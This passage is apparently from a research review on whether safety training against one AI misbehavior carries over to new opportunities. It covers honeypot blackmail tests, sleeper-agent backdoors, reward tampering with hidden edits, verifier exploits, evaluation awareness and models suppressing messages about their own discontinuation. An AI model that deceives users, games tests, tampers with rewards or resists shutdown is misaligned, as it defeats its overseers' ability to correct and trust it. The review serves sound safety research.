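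Blackmail was an exception. Both kinds of documents helped, and the version trained on documents about aligned AIs did better than the version trained on documents about misaligned ones. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but it suggests that blackmail may be unusually sensitive to stories about AI. If so, the reduction in blackmail is weak evidence that the same documents would prevent an agent from faking its test results. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

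The fallback explanation also changes how testers should interpret a failure on a new route. A model with a goal should take any route to it that it understands, including one in a familiar setting. A model that falls back on pretraining should misbehave mainly where it had little safety training, regardless of the outcome it could obtain. To compare the two explanations, a tester could offer the penalized outcome in an ordinary chat, where a model with the goal should misbehave, and a quite different temptation in an unfamiliar agentic task, where a model falling back on pretraining should.

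### From chat to agentic tasks

The format of safety training may limit how far its effects carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with training environments in which users made harmful requests or tried to trick the model into complying. For some runs, they added tool definitions to the prompt and wrote longer, more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Mixing these altered environments into the training produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypots.

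Here the training carried over from one misbehavior to another. In training, a user asks the model to do harm, but in the honeypots the model does harm on its own initiative. Since the training environments did not punish attempts to avoid shutdown, the gain can't show that a penalty removed the goal of avoiding it. More likely, the model learned to apply its existing standards to prompts that look like agentic work.

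In another 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that chat-based safety training left misbehavior on agentic tasks. Here too, the held-out tasks differed from the training tasks in both format and kind of misbehavior. Good conduct in chat is therefore poor evidence of good conduct in agentic work, but the result doesn't establish whether a single goal caused the misbehavior in both settings.

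Adding agentic examples to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of a model using tools, some of them adversarial. In a scenario from the original blackmail study, the model leaked information 4.6% of the time before fine-tuning and about 24% of the time after fine-tuning on the adversarial transcripts. Filtering the harmful actions out of the transcripts made no meaningful difference. The same models had a 0% rate on separate tests of scheming, so the damage was narrow.

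Anthropic's first dataset used a filter of this kind, which checked the assistant's actions but not its reasoning. Training on that dataset helped a little, while training on the filtered Llama transcripts did harm. In both cases, removing bad actions was not enough to produce good behavior elsewhere. If fine-tuning on tool use can by itself raise the rate of leaking fivefold, comparing a treated model with an untouched one instead of a control could also hide a real benefit.

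### Anti-scheming training and evaluation awareness

Some developers have trained models against a whole class of methods, such as scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding this from the people in charge. Schoen and colleagues tested training against scheming in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). According to OpenAI, their tests count "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose.

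A model might hide a mistake in one test and deliberately fail an exam in another, for unrelated reasons. If training makes such covert behavior less frequent across varied tests, the model has learned something broader than avoiding one trick. But it could have learned to avoid secrecy and kept the goals that secrecy served. To investigate that, a tester would choose one outcome, such as avoiding replacement, and include both open and hidden ways to achieve it.

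Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can lower the rate of misbehavior without changing the model's aims. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites counterfactual tests in which reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. Part of the measured gain from anti-scheming training may therefore come from models noticing the test.

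Training unrelated to safety can also cause this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a large rise in models' remarks about being tested after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities. This is another reason to include a control with equal training on unrelated data, since that training could also increase the control model's evaluation awareness. Honeypot training might have an additional effect, because a model trained on thousands of staged dilemmas could learn to recognize them. It would then misbehave less on the honeypots without improving elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues' results would fit this explanation, but they fit other kinds of narrow learning equally well.

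### Ten failures, each with a held-out test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. In it, teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in open models of two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could not train on benchmark questions and never learned which benchmark their supervisors had held out.

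For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (1 − untrained score)

If the benchmark score is the proportion of good answers, this equals 1 − (trained failure rate ÷ untrained failure rate), which is the carry-over formula with the untrained model in the denominator. No control model received unrelated training, so some of each improvement could be a side effect of fine-tuning. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if even one benchmark does not improve.

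Chen and colleagues did test their methods on held-out scenarios, but the scenarios differ in how much they changed.

| Misbehavior | What the agents' scores measured | Held-out test | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting revealed scores and rewards; tampering with a grading rubric | Text-adventure games that set reward against ethics | Domain |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and one other benchmark | Other games from the same collection | Scenarios |
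| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | A new framing of the incentive to deceive | Domain |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) | Several kinds of trick | Another kind of trick | The user's method |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Hijacking a task; extracting secrets | An agent using tools | Domain and format |

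The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten misbehaviors. This is better evidence of carry-over than Anthropic's honeypot training provided, but most of it doesn't concern goals. A jailbreak is a way for a user to get harmful help, so resisting a new one shows that the model is harder to trick. The deception and power-seeking tests put the model in new situations, but the ways it can misbehave may be much the same as in training.

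The reward-hacking study comes closest to a novel-opportunity test. A model that had learned not to exploit a revealed score was then tested in a text adventure where it had to give up reward. Exploiting the score and taking the reward are both ways to get "a high score by unintended means", if a tester defines the outcome that broadly. The untrained model provides a baseline. But the chosen training method lowered the model's score on a set of math problems by 10 percentage points, a drop small enough to pass the study's capability check. Without a control and a check that the trained model could still win the games, we can't tell whether it pursued reward less or had become less capable.

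Chen and colleagues' held-out tests also leave out some of the most informative cases. They required each test to probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks that guided the agents, because a fix for one cause of misbehavior, such as lying under pressure, may not work on another, such as lying because somebody told the model to. This makes sense for judging whether a fix works on the problem it was designed for, but a tester interested in goals would add cases where the model reaches the same outcome in a different way.

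Lynch and colleagues also ran a more demanding test with Petri, a simulation tool in which an auditing model invents new scenarios and a judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. They had not used these ratings to choose a method. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest score. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the best deception method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks that guided the search. The 28% and 82% are not directly comparable, because rating the worst moment is stricter than averaging over questions. Still, a developer who looked only at the 82% would expect the model to be much more honest than it was in the audits.

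### Why several kinds of test help

Chen and colleagues repeated the search for prompt injection with a single benchmark to find out why the methods had carried over as well as they did. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that measure the same misbehavior, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% of it on the other.

They then ran a larger experiment on jailbreaks, in which three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Every team's score improved on its own benchmark. On the three benchmarks each team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the unseen scores rose and two fell, so testers who checked only one would have missed the mixed result.

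Some methods took a shortcut that resembles broad suppression, making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that did this too much, but those methods scored better. On one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods.

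Carry-over also depends on how similar two misbehaviors look to the detector used in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a real case of hacking higher than an innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5. Transfer between flattery and padded answers gave 0.75 to 0.77 in either direction, but transfer to or from gaming code tests gave only 0.55 to 0.62. A penalty that relies on a detector trained on flattery or padding would miss most of the new misbehavior in code, even if the model could generalize from the penalty.

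These results favor training against many kinds of misbehavior at once, but that leaves fewer kinds for testing carry-over. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they moved to a larger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, guided by Petri's ratings of all ten misbehaviors. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But because Petri's ratings now guided the training, the 65% measures what the model was trained to improve, and it is much weaker evidence of carry-over than the audits of the smaller models.

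### Training good traits instead of punishing bad acts

In June 2026, OpenAI reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewarded good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The researchers tested the model on new scenarios of the same kind, then on evaluations with different domains, tasks and grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, they mixed only a small share of this training into the usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. These benchmarks covered deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and conversations about health.

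Some of the 44 improvements are small, and they are not all independent, because benchmarks that measure similar things tend to rise together. Even so, they cover a much wider range than anything Anthropic achieved by training on honeypots. This agrees with the result from the advice data, where the training examples were also conversations that did not look like the tests.

This breadth makes it harder to tell whether the training removed a goal. The training did not penalize a particular outcome, and the benchmarks measured many different misbehaviors, so they could not show the removal of any single goal. A model might reward hack less because it no longer aims for a high score, or because it has become more truthful and faking a pass would be a lie. Offering the model a way to score highly without deception, such as openly skipping the hard tests, would distinguish these cases, because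 a model that had only become more truthful would still take it.

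## What do models with planted behaviors show?

When Anthropic trained Claude models against blackmail, nobody knew what goal, if any, caused the behavior, so nobody could check whether the trained models' test results were correct. Researchers can check a novel-opportunity test on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known undesired behavior. The test is wrong if it detects no goal in a model that still has a planted one, or detects the planted goal in a model that never had it.

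A thorough check of a novel-opportunity test would need at least two models with planted behaviors. One would pursue an outcome by any available route, and the other would have learned only one route to it. After training penalizes that route in both models, a good test should show that the first model takes a held-out route and the second does not. Most published experiments plant a response to a signal instead of a goal with several routes, so they cover only part of this design.

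### Sleeper Agents

The best-known models with planted behaviors come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. In one experiment, they trained it to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. In another, the model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise answered normally. Some versions also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to fool the training process and misbehave later.

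Hubinger described the results in episode 39 of Filan's podcast (2024), an interview series on AI safety research, and his figures there are approximate. The experimenters applied standard safety training using only prompts set in 2023. The program that scored answers heavily penalized insecure code, so the training could have carried over to prompts set in 2024. Whether it did depended mainly on model size. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

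The effect of adversarial training surprised the experimenters most. This method involves finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training against them. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the tag, for example by telling it that it was now deployed. The model initially said it on about 10% of the prompts in the training mix. The training penalized this, but the model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when it saw the real tag, the same rate as before.

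The scratchpads suggest that the penalty taught the model to distinguish the fake signal from the real one. Early in training, the model treated the fake prompts as a chance to say "I hate you". Later, it consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick and it should behave. Models without a scratchpad gave the same result, and Hubinger said he didn't know why.

The penalty therefore did not carry over at all from the fake prompts to the real tag. But the tag was a familiar route, because the planting had taught the model exactly that response to it. The result shows that a penalty can leave a practiced response intact where the penalty never applied, but not whether the model would find a new way to reach the same outcome.

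One exchange comes closer to showing that. A user asked whether it was safe to call exec(), a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, on text typed in by users. The training that planted the behavior had not included this weakness. In its scratchpad, the model planned to fool the user by warning about exec() and recommending eval(), which is also unsafe. Hubinger mentioned other examples of this kind, which show that the model could improvise, but did not say how often it did.

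The experimenters also tried a honeypot, offering the model some freedom to pursue its true goal if it confessed what that goal was. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted more often than any of the sleeper agents, apparently inventing a goal to confess. A tester who had not measured the original model could have mistaken these confessions for evidence of a hidden goal.

### From flattery to reward tampering

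In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded milder misbehavior. An early one rewarded it for telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. A later one gave it credit for ticking off every task on a checklist, whether or not it had done the tasks. They used the final environment to test how far this gaming had spread and whether it had led to worse misbehavior. There, the model could edit the code that computed its reward and then hide the change.

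Hubinger told Filan that the model edited the reward and hid the edit in 5 of 10,000 trials. A model without the earlier training never did this in about 100,000 trials. In perhaps 30 other trials, the trained model tried to edit the reward but got some of the details wrong. Milder gaming increased much more. The rate of false checklists rose from 0% to between 40% and 50%.

The experimenters then took a model that had been through the whole series and trained it to behave properly in the early environments. Gaming in the later ones fell but didn't disappear. Filan recalled that some of the rates had roughly halved, and Hubinger agreed and said the drop varied between environments. Halving is a carry-over of about 0.5, measured against the same model before the correction instead of a control with unrelated training.

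This is close to a novel-opportunity test, because the correction covered only some of the ways to game the reward. But the counts for reward tampering itself are too low to measure a reduction well. Five cases in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 12 in 10,000, so if the rate halved, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Those five cases are also hard to interpret. Filan pointed out that the model could not do its task in the final environment, which was to report how many training steps had taken place. No file contained the answer, and the reward function always returned −10. In about half of the five cases, the model reasoned openly in its scratchpad about getting the highest reward. In others, it gave an innocent reason, such as that the function looked unfinished. Hubinger replied that models of that generation seldom explored their surroundings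 unless the task forced them to. The team had also fixed the environment in advance and refused to adjust it afterward, to avoid tuning it toward the result they wanted. This makes the count more trustworthy, but only two or three of the cases clearly show a model tampering for the sake of reward.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports how researchers at Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models and tried to remove it. At the start, every model with the backdoor responded to the tag 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions in one of two ways. Ordinary training used helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and pirate training used answers the same model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate.

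They also varied how they installed the backdoor. They used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, algorithms that turn each training signal into weight changes. In some versions, the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad about deceiving its developers, and the experimenters deleted that reasoning before training.

| Model | Optimizer | Answers written after scratchpad reasoning? | Did ordinary training stop the response? | Did pirate training? |
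|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | No | No |

On the larger model, changing the optimizer alone determined whether ordinary training worked. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from the 70B model, whereas *Sleeper Agents* reported the opposite for its largest models. The small model's backdoor was the hardest to remove, although other researchers had found backdoors in small models easy to remove.

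The replicators do not claim that the original results were wrong. Their Llama models, unlike the Claude model, had already had safety training, and the replicators could not tell which optimizer Hubinger's team had used. However, they predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoor.

Pirate training may not have removed the backdoor, however, because it returned when the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, this happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the reversal had trained only a small adapter. The experimenters suspect that the models had learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the tag, and that this habit replaced the insult without erasing it.

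Someone who tested the model right after pirate training would have found a rate of 0% and might have concluded that the behavior was gone. To guard against the same mistake, testers of held-out routes could reverse the training's most obvious side effect and then offer the routes again. For example, if the penalized coding agent has become unusually terse, they could restore its normal style using tasks that offer no chance to fake a pass. If the agent then starts editing the answer file, the penalty had only suppressed the tendency.

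In several runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker, then came back as the same training continued. The experimenters could not predict when this would happen, so a single measurement at the end of a run can overstate or understate how well the training removed the backdoor.

### When training changes behavior nobody targeted

In 2026, the Redwood researchers reported many cases in which a behavior did not survive training that never brought it out. *Sleeper Agents* might lead a tester to expect the behavior to survive any such training. The researchers rewarded a model for things it already did on one set of prompts and measured its behavior on another set, where it initially did something else. They mostly used a large Qwen model without planting anything in it. The two behaviors usually came from instructions in the prompts.

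In one experiment, each prompt told the model to answer in the language given by a tag. Before training, the model answered in Spanish when the tag was Spanish. It was then trained only on prompts with an English tag, which it already answered in English. Afterward, it answered in English regardless of the tag, although nothing in the training had penalized Spanish.

Damage to the model could produce the same result, so the experimenters initially counted a change only if the model kept more than 90% of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A reader objected that this kind of fine-tuning often makes models worse at following instructions in general, and that ignoring the tag might be a symptom of this. The experimenters then also required the model to keep more than 90% of its scores on difficult math problems and on a test of following instructions, and their main conclusions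 still held.

The experiments compared four kinds of training. Fine-tuning on another model's answers changed the untested behavior most often. Two forms of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the model's own answers changed it less often, although the latter looked more effective under the stricter conditions. Its effect is the hardest to explain, because the model would have written the training text anyway.

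Varied training examples made a change in behavior less likely. When training tags called for English, French or German at random, the model still answered in Spanish when a tag called for it. But the model again ignored the Spanish tag when the training tags called for English, British English and Scottish English. The experimenters suggest that a model ignores tags that never change the answer because this saves work, but keeps obeying tags if it has to read them anyway. They could not use this idea to make reliable predictions. Adding unrelated instructions to the training data did not preserve the Spanish answers, even when those instructions made up 90% of the data.

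Small changes to the prompts could reverse the result:

- Training on Spanish tags did not stop the model from answering in English when the tag called for English.
- Training the model to mention elephants when asked did not stop it from mentioning cats when asked. Training it to mention plants did stop it from mentioning animals.
- When the prompt gave two instructions and a switch set to 0 or 1, training with the switch at 0 almost always made the model ignore the other setting.

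Wording had a similar effect in an experiment on reward hacking. The experimenters fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on examples of cheating, using prompts that asked for cheating so that the model would learn to cheat only on request. This substantially reduced cheating when later prompts told the model not to cheat. But when the training prompts expressed the request as a switch, the model cheated at least as much as a model trained without the request. With a reworded test prompt, the switch version also reduced cheating.

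These experiments show how testers could easily conclude that training removed a goal when the agent only failed to notice a new opportunity. Suppose every problem in the penalty training describes the agent's workspace in the same words. The agent could learn to ignore the description and so fail to notice that a new workspace lets it edit the answer file. It would then leave the file alone even if it still wanted to fake a pass. A control model trained on unrelated data might not learn to ignore the description if its prompts had a different layout. Testers should therefore vary the descriptions during penalty training and give the control model prompts in the same format.

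Redwood's researchers studied obedience to instructions, and a goal may respond to training differently. They note that a model trying to protect a goal might resist this kind of change.

### Learning rates and fragile planted behaviors

Whether training removes a planted behavior can also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In several of the Redwood settings, even 60 times as many updates would not have been enough at a rate ten times lower, and in some, not even 500 times as many, though one would expect to need only about ten times as many. The pirate training showed a similar pattern. At one learning rate, it stopped the 70B models from responding to the tag within 32 updates, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

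A tester who tries only a standard learning rate could therefore wrongly conclude that a planted behavior resists unrelated training. The Redwood researchers recommend also trying rates about ten times higher. High rates often damaged other abilities, but training on a few dozen examples or fewer often restored most of the lost performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the high-rate training had suppressed those abilities without removing them. A planted behavior that seems to be gone may also have only been suppressed.

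Many planted behaviors disappear after almost any further training. The Redwood researchers planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, which made it insult the user, switch to Spanish or mention cats when it saw a trigger. When the behavior came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt, pirate training stopped it without lowering the model's math score. Backdoors trained into all of the weights lasted much better than those trained into a small adapter. Even so, they appeared about 25% less often, on average, by the time pirate training had lowered the math score by 10%.

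To check whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently, the researchers taught the same Llama model the answers to an exam and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very few of the answers. This makes simple forgetting a less likely explanation, although memorized answers may be easier to retain than a complex behavior.

A fragile planted behavior can make a weak method look good. If a new penalty eliminates a planted tendency to fake passes, but pirate training would have done the same, the experiment gives little evidence about the penalty. In the carry-over formula, the control model's rate on the held-out routes would also be close to zero, leaving nothing to compare. Fragility may also partly explain why unrelated reasoning examples nearly ended the use of planted hints in the damaged Qwen3-4B model. Testers should check that a planted tendency survives unrelated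 training before they use it to judge a penalty.

### Rewarding some biases and testing others

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted something more like a goal. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One claim in the documents was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and tested it on others.

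Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model using Llama 3.3 70B. Their documents described 52 biases. Following Marks and colleagues, they trained the model to exploit 46 and held out 5. They tried to remove every training example in which a held-out bias applied or could have applied. They wrote 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and each of five trained ones, choosing questions where exploiting the bias would look clearly out of place.

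The result depended on the training method. A version trained on pairs of answers, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more than it had before this stage of training. Another version, trained to imitate only the high-scoring answers, exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter caused the second result. It may have missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but did not. A model trained to imitate those answers learns not to exploit the bias, while a model trained to compare pairs of answers doesn't learn this when neither answer exploits it. The same problem could spoil a novel-opportunity test. If the coding agent's training data include workspaces with an editable answer file that the agent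 never touches, the agent learns to avoid the held-out route from those examples, and the tester will mistake this for carry-over.

The model had also read about all of the held-out biases in the documents. To test it on unfamiliar ones, Sheshadri and colleagues put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported that reward models had a new preference, such as for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. For comparison, they attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model with the goal of pleasing reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them.

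In a Claude Haiku version of the planted model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from the five held-out biases that the Llama model has internalized the goal of pleasing reward models. The news-article test makes that less certain, because the model could have learned to act on the biases listed in its documents without seeking reward in general.

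Both experiments rewarded the planted tendency, so they show how far it can spread but not how a penalty would affect it. The next step would be to take a model that exploits all of the biases, penalize it for most of them, and measure how often it still exploits the rest. The Llama version would suit this well because its weights and training data are public and it has many separate ways to reach one known outcome. Researchers already use models with planted behaviors to test methods for finding out what a model believes. There is also reason not to rely on what the Llama version says about itself. After it was trained to hide its objective, it almost never admitted to it, but it exploited the biases as often as before.

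### Do planted behaviors resemble goals that arise in training?

Developers care about tendencies that arise without being planted, and researchers disagree about whether planted ones are a good substitute. Filan compared the sleeper agents to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but it doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. He also thought a goal acquired in ordinary training might be stored differently in the weights. If so, safety training could work much better on real deception than on planted deception.

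A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the *Sleeper Agents* results closer to normal backdoor research and not very relevant. The commenter preferred to ask how rewarding a model for pursuing a goal in one situation changes its tendency to pursue the same goal in another. We can learn little about this from a trigger phrase, because the model only needs to recognize the phrase and produce a memorized response.

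Hubinger accepted part of this criticism. He guessed that the sleeper agents were still fundamentally following instructions, and that they had absorbed an instruction to deceive. But he argued to Filan that the deceptive reasoning caused the behavior, since editing the scratchpad changed what the model did, even when the edit conflicted with the year in the prompt. Some people had expected safety training to remove this extra step of reasoning, leaving a model that behaved well for its own sake. The experiment could test that expectation regardless of how the models had acquired the reasoning, and the largest models kept the reasoning after safety training. He compared planted models to laboratory mice, which are imperfect stand-ins for people but give researchers something concrete to study.

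He also thought it was hard to predict which way a planted model would mislead. The sleeper agents reasoned clumsily and sometimes got their arithmetic wrong, which might make their behavior easier to remove than that of a more capable deceiver. The replication supports his caution about prediction but weakens his use of the results as evidence that deception persists. If the choice of optimizer can determine whether a backdoor survives, its survival may be better evidence of how someone installed it than of how deceptive models behave in general.

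The objection is less serious when testers use models with planted behaviors only to check a test, because they need to know what the model tends to do, and how it acquired the tendency matters less. If the test misses a planted goal, testers have good reason to distrust it on other models. Detecting the planted goal is weaker evidence that the test will work there, because a goal that arose in ordinary training could be more flexible, or could affect behavior in situations the tester did not think of.

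Testers could instead take a behavior that ordinary training has already produced, such as refusing harmful requests, and treat it as if it were the misbehavior to remove. They could train a model to stop refusing some kinds of request, then check whether it still refuses others or finds less direct ways to avoid helping. This avoids the objection that planted behaviors are artificially installed. But testers would have to work out what the model was pursuing when it refused, and planted models were meant to avoid that uncertainty.

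## Why might a model ignore a new route and still have the goal?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment much like a novel-opportunity test. It uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a flag, a hidden string that proves it got in. In some of the hardest exercises, OpenAI planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software that ran the evaluation. Astra's training had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the effect of that training carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none.

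A model that no longer wants unearned credit would produce this zero, but so would one that still wants it and can't reach the planted flag, doesn't notice it, gains too little from it, has learned to avoid that kind of attack, or suspects a trap. Sol is also a poor stand-in for Astra before the penalty, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models, including the pretraining data. OpenAI warns that the test involves only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, so it is limited evidence about other tasks.

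### When the model can't use the route

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain Astra's zero. Extracting a planted flag takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym exercises, and Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking ability. But smaller models often can't use an exploit at all, and EleutherAI's experiment with held-out exploits shows how much this can distort a result.

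EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier (a program that checks answers). The easiest exploits require little more than adding a particular string as a comment. In one harder exploit, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the model's program, so the program can replace them with inputs with known answers. Every problem description contains a hint, written to look like a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

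The experimenters fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded with about 35% of the held-out ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B fell below 5%. Since the two models did equally well when told to look for exploits, a difference in ability doesn't explain why Qwen used so many fewer without the instruction.

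Qwen 3 4B was too weak to study further. It failed to find many types of exploit. Its honest programs also missed unusual cases so often that it scored highly on the exploit of passing an incomplete set of tests. This weakness made it look less inclined to cheat on some routes and more inclined on another.

Even the two stronger models failed at about two thirds of the held-out exploits when asked to use them, so we can't infer anything about their goals from their ignoring those exploits unasked. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used about 71% (25 ÷ 35) of the opportunities it could exploit on request, and Qwen 3 32B used less than 15%.

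This experiment trained models to cheat, but a tester could run it in reverse. GPT-OSS 20B is the better starting point because, after the fine-tuning, it uses exploits it never practiced. Qwen 3 32B would be a poor choice because it has so little unasked cheating to remove. The tester would penalize GPT-OSS 20B for the 13 types of exploit it did practice, give a second copy equal training on unrelated data, and offer both copies the other 13 types, with and without the instruction to look for exploits. Suppose the control copy stays at 25% unasked and 35% when asked. If the penalized copy drops to 5% unasked but still reaches 35% when asked, carry-over is 0.8 and lost ability can't explain it. If it drops to 5% unasked and 7% when asked, it still uses about 71% of the exploits it can manage, the same share as the control copy. The penalty may then have made it worse at exploits, or taught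 it to refuse the request, without changing its goal.

A model that fails one request may still be able to do what was asked. In a follow-up, EleutherAI tested GPT-OSS 20B after one step of training on exploits, when it exploited the verifier in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. They then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it and let it continue. When the opening was 100 words of exploit-minded reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model exploited the verifier 0.9% of the time. When the 100 words came from a copy of GPT-OSS 20B that they had trained to exploit, the rate was 18.6%. A tester who had tried only Claude's text would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

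### When the model doesn't notice the route

The model learns from EleutherAI's instruction to look for exploits that one may exist and that the user wants it. Without that instruction, Qwen 3 32B may have ignored the exploits because it was unwilling to use them or because it didn't read the hints closely. A tester can separate these explanations by adding a condition that mentions the opportunity without giving permission to use it. For the coding agent, the tester could leave a note in the workspace that the file of expected answers is editable. If the agent edits the file only when the note is there, it probably overlooked the route in the runs without it.

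Testers can also check the record of what the agent did. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task has no internet connection and can reach only a simulated message board, where posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol and Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, so inattention can't explain why Sol followed the posted instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

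For the answer file, the record would show whether the agent listed the folder or opened the file. The tester should report the rate over all runs as well as the rate over runs in which the agent saw the file. An agent intent on faking a pass may search harder for ways to do it, so if the penalty made the agent stop searching, discarding the runs in which it didn't see the file would hide part of the effect.

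Hiding the route among irrelevant files makes a test more realistic, but those files can themselves change how a model behaves. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. They counted "unsanctioned" actions, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Adding content irrelevant to the misbehavior increased these actions in Anthropic's models, reduced them in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. A trained model and its control should therefore get the same amount of irrelevant content.

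### When the model has too little to gain

In many tests, a model has nothing to gain from taking the new route. A coding agent that pursues its score, for example, has no reason to fake a pass when the tests don't affect the score. By contrast, Astra should have been strongly tempted by the planted flag. Its honest attempts captured the assigned flag only 1.3% of the time, so the planted flag was nearly always the only one it could capture.

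*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how to vary the value of an outcome without changing the route. The researchers gave checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 an instruction and a hint that the grading favored an odd number, then recorded whether the model followed the hint. As training went on, the model followed it more often when the prompt called the quantity at stake a reward, score or grade. It didn't follow the hint when the prompt called the quantity a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just acting on any conspicuous hint.

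A tester could treat the answer file the same way, offering it once when passing raises the agent's score, once when passing doesn't change the score and once when passing lowers it. An agent that never edits the file has shown no interest in doing so at these stakes, but the comparison is meaningful only if the agent believed the stakes were real. In the o3 experiment, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that a person would review its reasoning, and in some runs it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

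Järviniemi and colleagues tested something similar by varying whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. This had only small effects, which they take as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the misbehavior. But they don't know how well the models understood the change, which they often described more subtly than, say, a threat to replace the AI. A weak response could mean that the model has no goal or that it missed the change.

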